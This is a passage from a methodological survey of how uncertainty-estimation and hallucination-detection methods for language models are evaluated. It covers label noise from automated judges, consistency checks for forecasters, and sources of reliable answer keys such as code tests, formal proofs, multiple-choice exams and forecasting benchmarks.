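*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this link holds on harder data. It used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute. One dataset contained political statements that a fact-checking site had rated. With a prompt about which statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Other datasets contained almost only safe computer commands, or mixed maths problems with political opinions. A good method should give the opinions intermediate scores.

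Every existing method did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled answers from an easier task, helped only sometimes. Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used labelled answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so even these results somewhat overstate performance without labels.

### Why examples of errors matter

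Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what a detector could achieve with unlimited time. In their setup, a possible world is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of candidate worlds, sees true statements from the real one, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct answer to whether the language model ever produces a false statement.

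They prove that a detector that sees only true statements can succeed if and only if it could also identify the real world among the candidates. This is impossible for most collections of worlds, as a standard example from the theory of language learning shows. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Only statement 1 is true in world 1, only statements 1 and 2 are true in world 2, and so on. In one further world, every statement is true. The language model asserts every statement, so only in that last world is it free of errors.

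Suppose the detector sees statement 1 again and again. It must eventually report errors, because this may be world 1. Then it sees statement 2 until it reports errors again, then statement 3, and so on forever. The whole sequence fits the world where everything is true, but the detector reports errors infinitely often, so it never settles on the right verdict.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. That example is mistaken, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the unknown number. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

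If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for any list of worlds. The detector reports no errors until it receives a false statement that the model asserts.

This is a strong argument for collecting examples of errors, but its practical reach is limited. The theorem requires the detector to succeed in every candidate world and to determine whether the model ever makes an error. It doesn't rule out a useful confidence score, which only has to be right about how often errors occur in the actual world.

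Labelled answers don't guarantee success either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training that doesn't favour any robustly capable agent over another can't guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

### What consistency checks can do

Checks that use no labelled answers can still show that uncertainty estimates are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so they can't both be right, and we can tell this before the election is decided.

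The Brier score, where lower is better, measures how much consistency improves the forecasts. If one of the two parties wins, the original pair scores (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. Forecasts of 50% each score 0.25 whichever party wins, so they are certain to do better, but only by 0.01. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are also consistent, but they score 0.81 if the unlikely party wins.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inconsistency predicts poor forecasts. The researchers collected 242 questions from forecasting websites and generated 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They used these to build groups of logically related questions for ten consistency checks. They then asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a probability on each question separately. They measured inconsistency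 by arbitrage, the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

These are the correlations between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores for some of the checks. A positive number means less consistent models made worse forecasts.

| Check | Requirement | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
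| Paraphrase | Same question, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities looks very useful, but the negation check's correlation with Brier scores had the wrong sign on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those for the combined checks. A second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66.

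A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check, the negation check and one other. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check is more informative.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not become reliably more accurate. This isn't surprising, because the guaranteed gain covers a group of related questions as a whole. Lowering the Democrats' chance of winning from 60% to 50% makes that single forecast worse if they win.

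The correlations depend on knowing how the questions turned out. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Using those checks to rank forecasters today assumes that the pattern from the summer of 2024 will hold for newer models and more distant events.

### The bootstrapping problem

Philosophers study a closely related question, which is how anyone can know that a source is reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* (2013) discusses an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she doesn't know whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Almost everyone finds this reasoning absurd, since she has never checked the tank.

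The example is awkward for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it. Roxanne's belief about the tank meets that standard each time, and her conclusion seems to follow from such beliefs. Stewart Cohen proposed in 2002 that people can learn from a source only if they already know it to be reliable. But *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* notes that this principle would rule out basic knowledge, which is knowledge from a source whose reliability nobody has established first. Without basic knowledge, it is hard to see how anyone could start learning.

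Some reliabilists therefore accept circular reasoning and argue that it is less bad than it looks. One defence is that Roxanne's argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the gauge but may still give knowledge to someone who doesn't doubt it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* objects that a person may have no doubts simply because they know nothing about the source, and finds no completely satisfactory solution. Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback* also rejects recent attempts to defend knowledge gained this way.

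The defenders are right that every check eventually relies on something nobody has fully checked. This includes external validation, because an answer key comes from people or books that someone decided to trust. But an answer key can still show that the model is wrong, just as a dipstick can show that a gauge is wrong. A gauge stuck at "full" would pass Roxanne's test every time, while a dipstick would reveal the fault as soon as the tank ran low.

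## Is the usual test of uncertainty methods circular?

An answer key holds facts from outside the model, but a grader still has to compare the model's answers with it. If the key has "John Astin" and the model writes "Gomez was voiced by the actor John Astin", the grader has to decide whether the two match. In most tests of uncertainty methods, the grader is a program or another language model, and its mistakes affect the results.

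### The test, step by step

The usual test has five steps:

1. A researcher takes a set of questions with reference answers, such as TriviaQA.
2. The language model answers each question.
3. The uncertainty method gives each answer a score, without access to the reference answer.
4. A correctness function compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong.
5. The researcher computes the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

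Much of what researchers believe about these methods comes from tests like this. For example, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods and concluded that the eigenvalue sum and a closely related score did best overall. Any such ranking depends on the labels from the fourth step.

The test uses the reference answer only at that step, but this is enough to make it external in design. For example, Gemma repeatedly names "The Gangster" as Walter Matthau's first film, so semantic entropy is close to zero. The answer key lists "The Kentuckian", so the test counts Gemma's answer as a confident error.

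Chen and colleagues say the field has no external check comparable to the Adjusted Rand Index, yet acknowledge that the AUROC uses correctness labels. Both statements can be true only if the labels don't count as a proper outside reference. Chen and colleagues do argue that correctness functions are noisy and biased, and they call using one language model to score another on open-ended tasks circular reasoning. This objection concerns how researchers carry out the fourth step, and its strength depends on what information the judge has.

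*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reprints a widely used prompt from Farquhar and colleagues. The judge is given the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and has to decide whether the two answers mean the same. A judge that would make the same mistake as Gemma about Matthau can still tell that "The Gangster" and "The Kentuckian" are different titles. The test would be circular in the way Chen and colleagues describe only if the judge weren't given the expected answer, because it would then have to rely on its own knowledge and would probably mark the error as right.

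Even with a reference answer, the same mistake can affect both the label and the uncertainty score. Suppose one model groups the sampled answers for semantic entropy and also marks answers against the reference, and it wrongly treats "Mary Shelley" and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" as different people. If the sampled answers include both names, the mistake raises the semantic entropy. If the reference has the short name and the answer being marked has the long one, the mistake also causes a correct answer to be labeled wrong. The higher entropy then counts as detecting an error that doesn't exist.

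### Marking by word overlap

Many tests use a simpler correctness function that counts shared words. The most common is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Let precision be the share of the answer's words in that sequence, and recall the share of the reference's words. The usual version of the score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

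These made-up cases show how it behaves:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1.00 |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 |
| John F. Kennedy | Robert F. Kennedy | 0.67 |

Calculating the AUROC requires labelling each answer right or wrong, so the researcher also has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the correct sentence about Paris counts as wrong and the wrong Kennedy counts as right. A cutoff of 0.1 fixes the first mistake but not the second. Published tests have used cutoffs from 0.1 to 1, and some of these have been reported inconsistently. Chen and colleagues report that Kuhn and colleagues used 0.3, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.5.

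Some problems come from the software. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared sequences of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard implementation of ROUGE-2 returns zero if either text has fewer than two words, and that of BLEU returns zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words. A model that answers "Paris" when the reference answer is "Paris" therefore scores zero on both measures.

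Other correctness functions convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how similar the two lists are. They need a cutoff too.

Santilli and colleagues compared these functions with human judgments. Four annotators each marked 450 answers to questions from three datasets, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Model judges agreed best with the annotators, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall and requires every word of the reference answer to appear. Some of the other functions agreed with the annotators no better than chance, because their cutoffs gave nearly every answer the same label.

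All 450 answers came from one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the main judge was a larger model from the same family, so the comparison doesn't show whether this judge would do as well on answers from other models.

### When the label and the score share a bias

A correctness function can do more damage when its mistakes follow a pattern that also affects the uncertainty score. Length is the best-documented case. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

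| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong | 25 | 25 |

In one example, an uncertainty method gives short answers higher confidence, based only on their length. Its scores don't help the user judge whether an answer is correct. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer gets higher confidence in a quarter of the pairs, lower confidence in another quarter and equal confidence in the remaining half, so the AUROC is 0.50.

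Now suppose the correctness function marks ten of the long right answers as wrong, because the extra words dilute the overlap. The labels say that 25 short and 15 long answers are right, and that 25 short and 35 long answers are wrong. This gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs, of which 25 × 35 = 875 are in the correct order and 1,150 are ties. The AUROC is now

(875 + 575) / 2,400 = 0.60.

The length method seems to work, although it is useless. Another method that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.60 would get only 0.58 with these labels, so the useless method would rank above it. If the ten mistakes had been split evenly between short and long answers, the length method would have stayed at 0.50.

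Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real tests. They combined eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions, on four datasets and four models with about seven billion parameters each. Changing only the correctness function changed which methods ranked highest. Answer length was competitive with established methods when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when they came from model judges.

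One cause is that each extra token tends to lower the probability of the whole answer, and extra words tend to lower its ROUGE-L F1 score. The effect was probably stronger in this test because the researchers asked for a complete sentence, while the reference answers were mostly a few words. A test with one-word answers would limit the effect.

Classifiers trained on marked answers also moved up and down the ranking. One likely reason is that a classifier learns the mistakes of the correctness function that marked its training data. It then scores higher for reproducing them if the same function marks the test answers.

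Santilli and colleagues prove with a short calculation that the measured AUROC is too high if a correctness function tends to mark answers right when the method is confident in them, regardless of the truth, and too low if it tends to do the reverse. Length is only one possible cause. Rare words can make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with the reference answer. A judge that favours assertive writing might similarly inflate the AUROC of a method that prompts the model to state its confidence, but this is a conjecture, and the effect would be harder to detect than that of length.

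Length can carry some information about errors, since a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that adjusting uncertainty scores for length made them worse in almost every kind of test. These included writing code and writing text under set constraints, where a program checks the result exactly. Removing the influence of length from every method would probably discard some of this information.

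### Choosing a favourable correctness function

A researcher who can choose among correctness functions can also choose the result. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much freedom this gives. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked among the top three in question-answering tests. They did this once with labels from a range of model judges, averaging the results, and once with whichever correctness function suited the method best. These are five of the methods:

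| Method | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (based on the average token log-probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| TokenSAR (weights tokens by their importance to the meaning) | 6.2% | 6.2% |

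If the rankings were random, each method would be in the top three about 21% of the time. Three of these methods go from below 21% to well above it, even though the methods don't change.

The baseline in this experiment is an average over model judges, not human labels, so 12.5% may not be the true figure for any method. The experiment also doesn't show that researchers choose their correctness functions this way. It does show that a good ranking means little if the researcher chose the function after seeing the results. Choosing the function in advance would remove this freedom, but not the function's own biases.

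### Random mistakes

Suppose instead that the correctness function makes mistakes at random, with no connection to the uncertainty score. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a formula for this case. If the true AUROC is A and each label has a probability p of being flipped, the measured AUROC is on average

A(1 − 2p) + p.

The derivation starts with a pair of answers, one labelled right and one labelled wrong. Both labels are correct with probability (1 − p)², and the method then ranks the pair as the labels imply with probability A. Both labels are flipped with probability p², and the method then matches them with probability 1 − A. In the remaining cases, one label is flipped, so the answers are really both right or both wrong and the method matches the labels with probability 1/2. Adding these cases gives a measured AUROC of A(1 − 2p) + p. With a true AUROC of 0.80 and 10% of labels flipped,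 the measured value is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.

But the formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Flipping 10% of the labels marks 90 right answers as wrong and leaves 90 of the 100 wrong answers marked as wrong. Half of the answers marked as wrong are then actually right, and the method can't be expected to give them low confidence.

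A more general calculation in the appendix of Santilli and colleagues covers this case. Let r be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and let w be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(r + w − 1).

Here r is 810/820 and w is 90/180, so an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.65. The formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues would still predict 0.74. The gap grows as the model gets better:

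| Share of answers that are right | Labels flipped | Measured AUROC when the true value is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 96% | 10% | 0.58 |
| 96% | 2% | 0.70 |

These accuracies are realistic. In the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, instruction-tuned models correctly answered between 92% and 96% of questions on SQuAD, where the prompt includes the passage containing the answer. At 96% accuracy, even a correctness function that is right 98% of the time reduces a method's lead over chance by a third.

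Random labelling mistakes affect all methods in the same way, so on average they don't change the ranking as long as the labels are better than chance. Santilli and colleagues therefore call the AUROC "unbiased" in this case, although their appendix shows that it moves towards 0.5. On the model that gets 90% right, two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would score 0.65 and 0.62, and the smaller gap can easily reverse in a limited sample.

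Grading mistakes distort comparisons between models more, because the same rate of mistakes lowers measured AUROC more on an accurate model than on a weak one. If semantic entropy has the same measured AUROC on a small model and a more accurate large one, it may work better on the large one.

### How often do researchers check the labels?

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main archive for computational linguistics. About 60% used the AUROC, and 91% used an automated correctness function to label answers. The most common functions were model judges, in 26 papers, followed by word overlap, in 19. Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify how seven papers had marked the answers. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, only 14, or 23%, checked those labels against human judgments.

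They then measured how much this neglect can affect results. They had four Llama and Qwen models answer 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. One of the two authors marked every answer by hand. They computed the AUROC of seven uncertainty methods, first with the human labels and then with labels from many automated judges, including word-overlap functions. They sorted the judges by F1, which combines the share of answers marked right that are right with the share of right answers that the judge recognises. They counted judges above 0.7 as good and those below 0.3 as bad.

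The largest drop in AUROC under good judges was for TriviaQA answers from the Llama model with eight billion parameters. Stated confidence was the best method for these answers. Its AUROC was 0.92 on the human labels and, on average, 0.11 lower under good judges.

Averaging their published changes over all the combinations of model and question set gives a less alarming picture for good judges and a worse one for the rest:

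| Method's rank on human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Worst | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

Ilia and Aziz present the heavy losses of the best methods as a newly discovered effect. Random mistakes would produce part of it anyway, because they shrink every AUROC towards 0.5 and so lower the highest scores most. In the Llama example, the best method's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.81, a loss of 26% of its distance from 0.5. The same proportion would take 0.05 off the worst method's 0.69, but that method lost 0.07.

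Random mistakes by a judge can't explain why the worst methods score higher under bad judges, because such mistakes never move an AUROC away from 0.5. On TriviaQA answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC of entropy over different wordings rose from 0.67 to 0.96, far above the best method's true value of 0.82. This looks like a shared bias, in which the method and the judge both respond to wording. Some bad judges accept an answer only if it matches a reference word for word. A bare answer such as "Paris" is more likely to match, and also more likely to recur in identical form when the model answers again, which lowers the entropy.

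High agreement with people doesn't rule out such problems. Judges with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of the methods. The length example shows why. Both correctness functions have an F1 of 0.89, but the one that marked ten long right answers as wrong makes a useless method look good, while the one that spread its mistakes over short and long answers doesn't.

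### Are model judges good enough?

Santilli and colleagues recommend replacing word overlap with a model judge, and their evidence supports this for short factual answers. The model judges agreed best with people and were not very sensitive to answer length. But word overlap can also work well. Among the automated judges that Ilia and Aziz tested on Llama's answers to TriviaQA, ROUGE-L was one of the three best with a cutoff of 0.1 and middling with a cutoff of 0.3. Another of the three was the Llama model that had written the answers. It was given the reference answers, so it didn't have to rely on the learned information that had produced its errors.

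A judge that works on trivia can fail on other tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on a task where the model must write text that satisfies set constraints. Many different texts are acceptable, and a program can check each one exactly. When judges were asked whether the answer meant the same as the reference, they failed to reproduce the true ranking of uncertainty methods. Only the largest judges produced rankings that correlated with the true one, and only after the researchers changed the prompt to present the reference as an example.

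Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model both as the judge and in the uncertainty method, although they expect the damage to be limited because good judges make few mistakes. Using a judge from another model family is a precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because models that have learned from similar text may misread the same answers.

### Using several judges

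A judge's labels can change with the prompt, the model or the run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with one judge, this variation can give the AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. They propose computing the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. Four judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half, and they saw little benefit beyond ten. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

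Averaging the AUROCs from several judges makes the result more stable, but it doesn't remove the bias towards 0.5. Suppose half the answers are right and a method's true AUROC is 0.80. If each of three judges flips 10% of the labels at random, each gives an AUROC of about 0.74, and so does their average. Taking a majority vote on each label before computing the AUROC would work better. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of answers, and the AUROC is about 0.78.

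Neither approach helps with mistakes that all the judges share. If every judge favors short answers, averaging their judgments keeps that bias. Disagreement among judges can at least help identify questions that need a closer look, and Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using it to exclude faulty ones.

### A small set of human labels

People can catch the shared mistakes. Ilia and Aziz recommend marking a small sample by hand, then computing every method's AUROC on that sample twice, once with the human labels and once with the judge's. If the two sets of labels rank the methods differently, the judge is unsuitable for the test, even if it agrees with people on most answers. The check has to use the same uncertainty methods as the full test, because a judge's mistakes can distort the results for some methods but not others.

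In their experiments, 100 answers per combination of model and question set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones, but that isn't enough to rank methods that perform similarly. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. The problem is worse for accurate models, because a random sample of 100 answers from a model that gets 96% of questions right will contain only about four errors. A researcher could look for more errors by checking extra answers that the judge marked wrong, but would then have to correct for the uneven sampling.

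Researchers can also use a human-labelled sample to estimate r and w, and then reverse the shrinkage caused by random mistakes. In the example where 90% of answers are right, this would bring the measured 0.65 back to about 0.80. The correction fails if the judge's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, so researchers have to check that as well.

Human labels aren't perfect either. A second annotator marked two of the sets that Ilia and Aziz used. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on TriviaQA but only 0.75 on the ambiguous questions, where it is less clear what counts as right.

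Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), cited by Ielanskyi and colleagues, warn that even high agreement with people may not be enough to remove a judge's biases. According to their paper on evaluating language models in general, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*, adding a judge to a set of human labels can help no more than doubling that set when the models being tested are at the frontier and no stronger model is available to judge them. Researchers who test uncertainty methods on the most capable models should therefore expect to need many answers verified by people or by an exact check.

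## Where can trustworthy answer keys come from?

For some tasks, a program can determine whether an answer is right without interpreting its wording. It can run a piece of code or compare two numbers, and it will give the same verdict every time. These are the main sources of labels that can do without a model judge:

| Source | What produces the label | Main cost | Uses it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
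| Code | a program runs tests | writing good tests | programming |
| Mathematical answers | a program compares values | experts to write problems | calculation |
| Formal proofs | a proof checker | stating the problem in a formal language | mathematical research |
| Multiple choice | a comparison with the correct option | almost nothing for an existing exam | exams, sorting into categories |
| Tool calls | a comparison with a reference call | writing reference calls | automated actions, such as payments |
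| Forecasts | the event itself | waiting | planning |
| Claims in long answers | a comparison of each claim with sources | finding and reading the sources | medical and legal writing |

### Code and mathematics

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, uses problems that people have reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model sees the report and the unfixed code and has to write a fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The fix counts as right only if it passes every test. Once the tests exist, labelling another answer takes only computing time.

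In mathematics, a program can check the final answer. FrontierMath is a set of problems that typically take a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. Only that answer is checked, so a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning is still marked correct.

A formal proof doesn't need an answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 open problems that AI systems have to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program checks every step, so it can grade answers that nobody knew before. This only works if someone has translated the problem into Lean correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that an earlier project had translated 50 of the problems and that Epoch used AI for the other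 18 translations, which may contain errors.

These problems are currently too hard for testing confidence scores. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two. An AUROC of 0.80 based on two right answers and 66 wrong ones would have a standard error of about 0.2.

### Multiple choice and exams

Most people ask models questions without listing the possible answers. To test confidence scores in that setting, *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes multiple-choice questions, removes the options from the prompt, and treats each option as if the model had written it. For example, one question asks what climate is generally described in terms of, and the options include "sand" and "local weather conditions". The researcher inserts each option where the model's answer would go and computes a confidence score for it. The exam's key already identifies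 the correct option, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is correct.

Three of the four people who wrote Chen and colleagues' position paper also worked on this method, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's claim that the field lacks external validation. Liu and colleagues present the method as a complement to the usual test, and its results broadly agree with existing tests. It works only for scores given to individual answers, so it can't test semantic entropy, which gives the answers "sand" and "local weather conditions" the same value.

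The method also tests scores on answers the model might never give. Suppose each question has one right option, one tempting wrong option and two absurd ones. A score that is equal for the right and tempting options, and lower for the absurd ones, has an AUROC of (2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. If the model only writes the right or the tempting answer, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 on the model's own answers.

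Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Scale Labs asks models to state their confidence and computes a version of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*, a secondary source, reports early errors of 89% for GPT-4o and more than 70% for models trained to reason. It also reports that a language model helped check the answers, so the test isn't entirely free of model judges.

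Those errors were large partly because the models got most questions wrong, and the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Scale Labs lists a top accuracy of 60.6% on the exam's Diamond version, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2%. At 60.6% accuracy, average overconfidence can't exceed about 39 points, so higher accuracy could have removed much of the old error without models getting better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

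### Tool calls

Language models increasingly act through other software by writing function calls, which name an operation and give its settings. If a user asks for a bank transfer, for example, the settings might include the amount and the recipient. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores can catch incorrect calls before a system carries them out.

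They used a public benchmark with a reference call for each request. A program converts the model's call and the reference into syntax trees, which represent their structure, and checks whether they match. Differences in spacing or in the order of the settings don't matter. The tests covered eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and these are the average AUROCs:

| Score | Requests the model can fulfil | Including requests it can't fulfil |
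|---|---|---|
| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than the probability of a single answer, which takes much less computation. The gap is small, given that the standard error for a single model is typically 0.02 to 0.03, but semantic entropy clearly doesn't have the advantage it often has on ordinary questions.

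The likely reason is that function calls leave little room for variation. The average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on a set of ordinary questions. In one error, a Qwen model added the setting "year=1882" to a call that shouldn't have had it. All the sampled calls had the same meaning, so comparing them did not reveal the error, but the model had given the token "year" a slightly reduced probability. Grouping the samples by syntax tree raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74. Semantic entropy matched the simpler score on requests the model could fulfil when it used either a higher temperature or 30 samples instead of ten.

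The scores would be of some practical use. Ye and colleagues measured uncertainty with a version of answer probability that ignores tokens required by the syntax, then rejected the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty. Accuracy on the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks, and from 79% to 86% on tasks that required choosing among functions and making several calls. One in seven of the remaining calls on the harder tasks was still wrong, which is far too many for bank transfers.

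### Forecasts

A forecasting question has no answer yet when the model states its confidence, so the model can't have memorised it. The question "Will inflation exceed 3% in December?", for example, comes with a deadline and a source that will settle it, such as a statistics office. Once the question is settled, which is called resolution, the forecast gets a Brier score. Unlike a consistency check, resolution can reveal forecasts that are consistent with each other but wrong.

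The main drawback of forecasting questions is the time they take. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, waits 50 days before ranking a new system because the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. Small tests are also very noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster loses to a noisier one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

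ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a difference at least this large would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. This result is consistent with parity but doesn't establish it.

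Some recent results use the Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale where 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a difficulty-adjusted index of 71.0 for its system on 400 questions, compared with 70.9 for the median superforecaster. The formula may be one minus the square root of the Brier score, which matches all three points. If so, an index of 71 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.084. The 400 questions had already been resolved, so this test also depends on keeping the outcomes out of the system's training data and search results.

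The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while AI systems now answer different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and plans a new round with superforecasters.

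The adjustment for difficulty also relies on other people's forecasts. *The copier line* finds that for questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price. A system that copied the price on the day its forecast was due would therefore get an adjusted score of zero. The superforecasters' score was −0.0173, slightly better than copying the price would give.

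These results are for whole systems, which often use web search and several models, and they don't show whether a chatbot's confidence in a historical fact is accurate. A Brier score also can't show whether a system's weakness is calibration or resolution unless the score is broken into separate terms for each.

### When the key is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the key lists 14. A model that answers 12 with 95% confidence may have good reason to be confident, but the test counts its answer as a confident error. A model that answers 9 is correctly marked wrong. Unless a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, an error in the key affects only the scoring of right answers.

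In this made-up example, a model answers 1,000 questions with perfectly calibrated confidence, and 5% of the key's entries are wrong:

| Confidence | Answers | Actually right | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 722 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 95 |

At 95% confidence, the number of apparent errors rises from 40 to 78, so mistakes in the key account for almost half of them. The calibration error rises from zero to 4.3 points, and the model looks overconfident.

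Like grading mistakes, bad entries in the key cause a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. The same 5% of bad entries causes 7% of the apparent errors of a model that is right 60% of the time, but 83% of those of a model that is right 99% of the time. A researcher who collects confident errors from a very accurate model may therefore mostly be collecting mistakes in the key.

Careful checking doesn't always prevent this. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). That percentage can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and bad tests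 cause failures. But those 82 alone are 16% of the 500.

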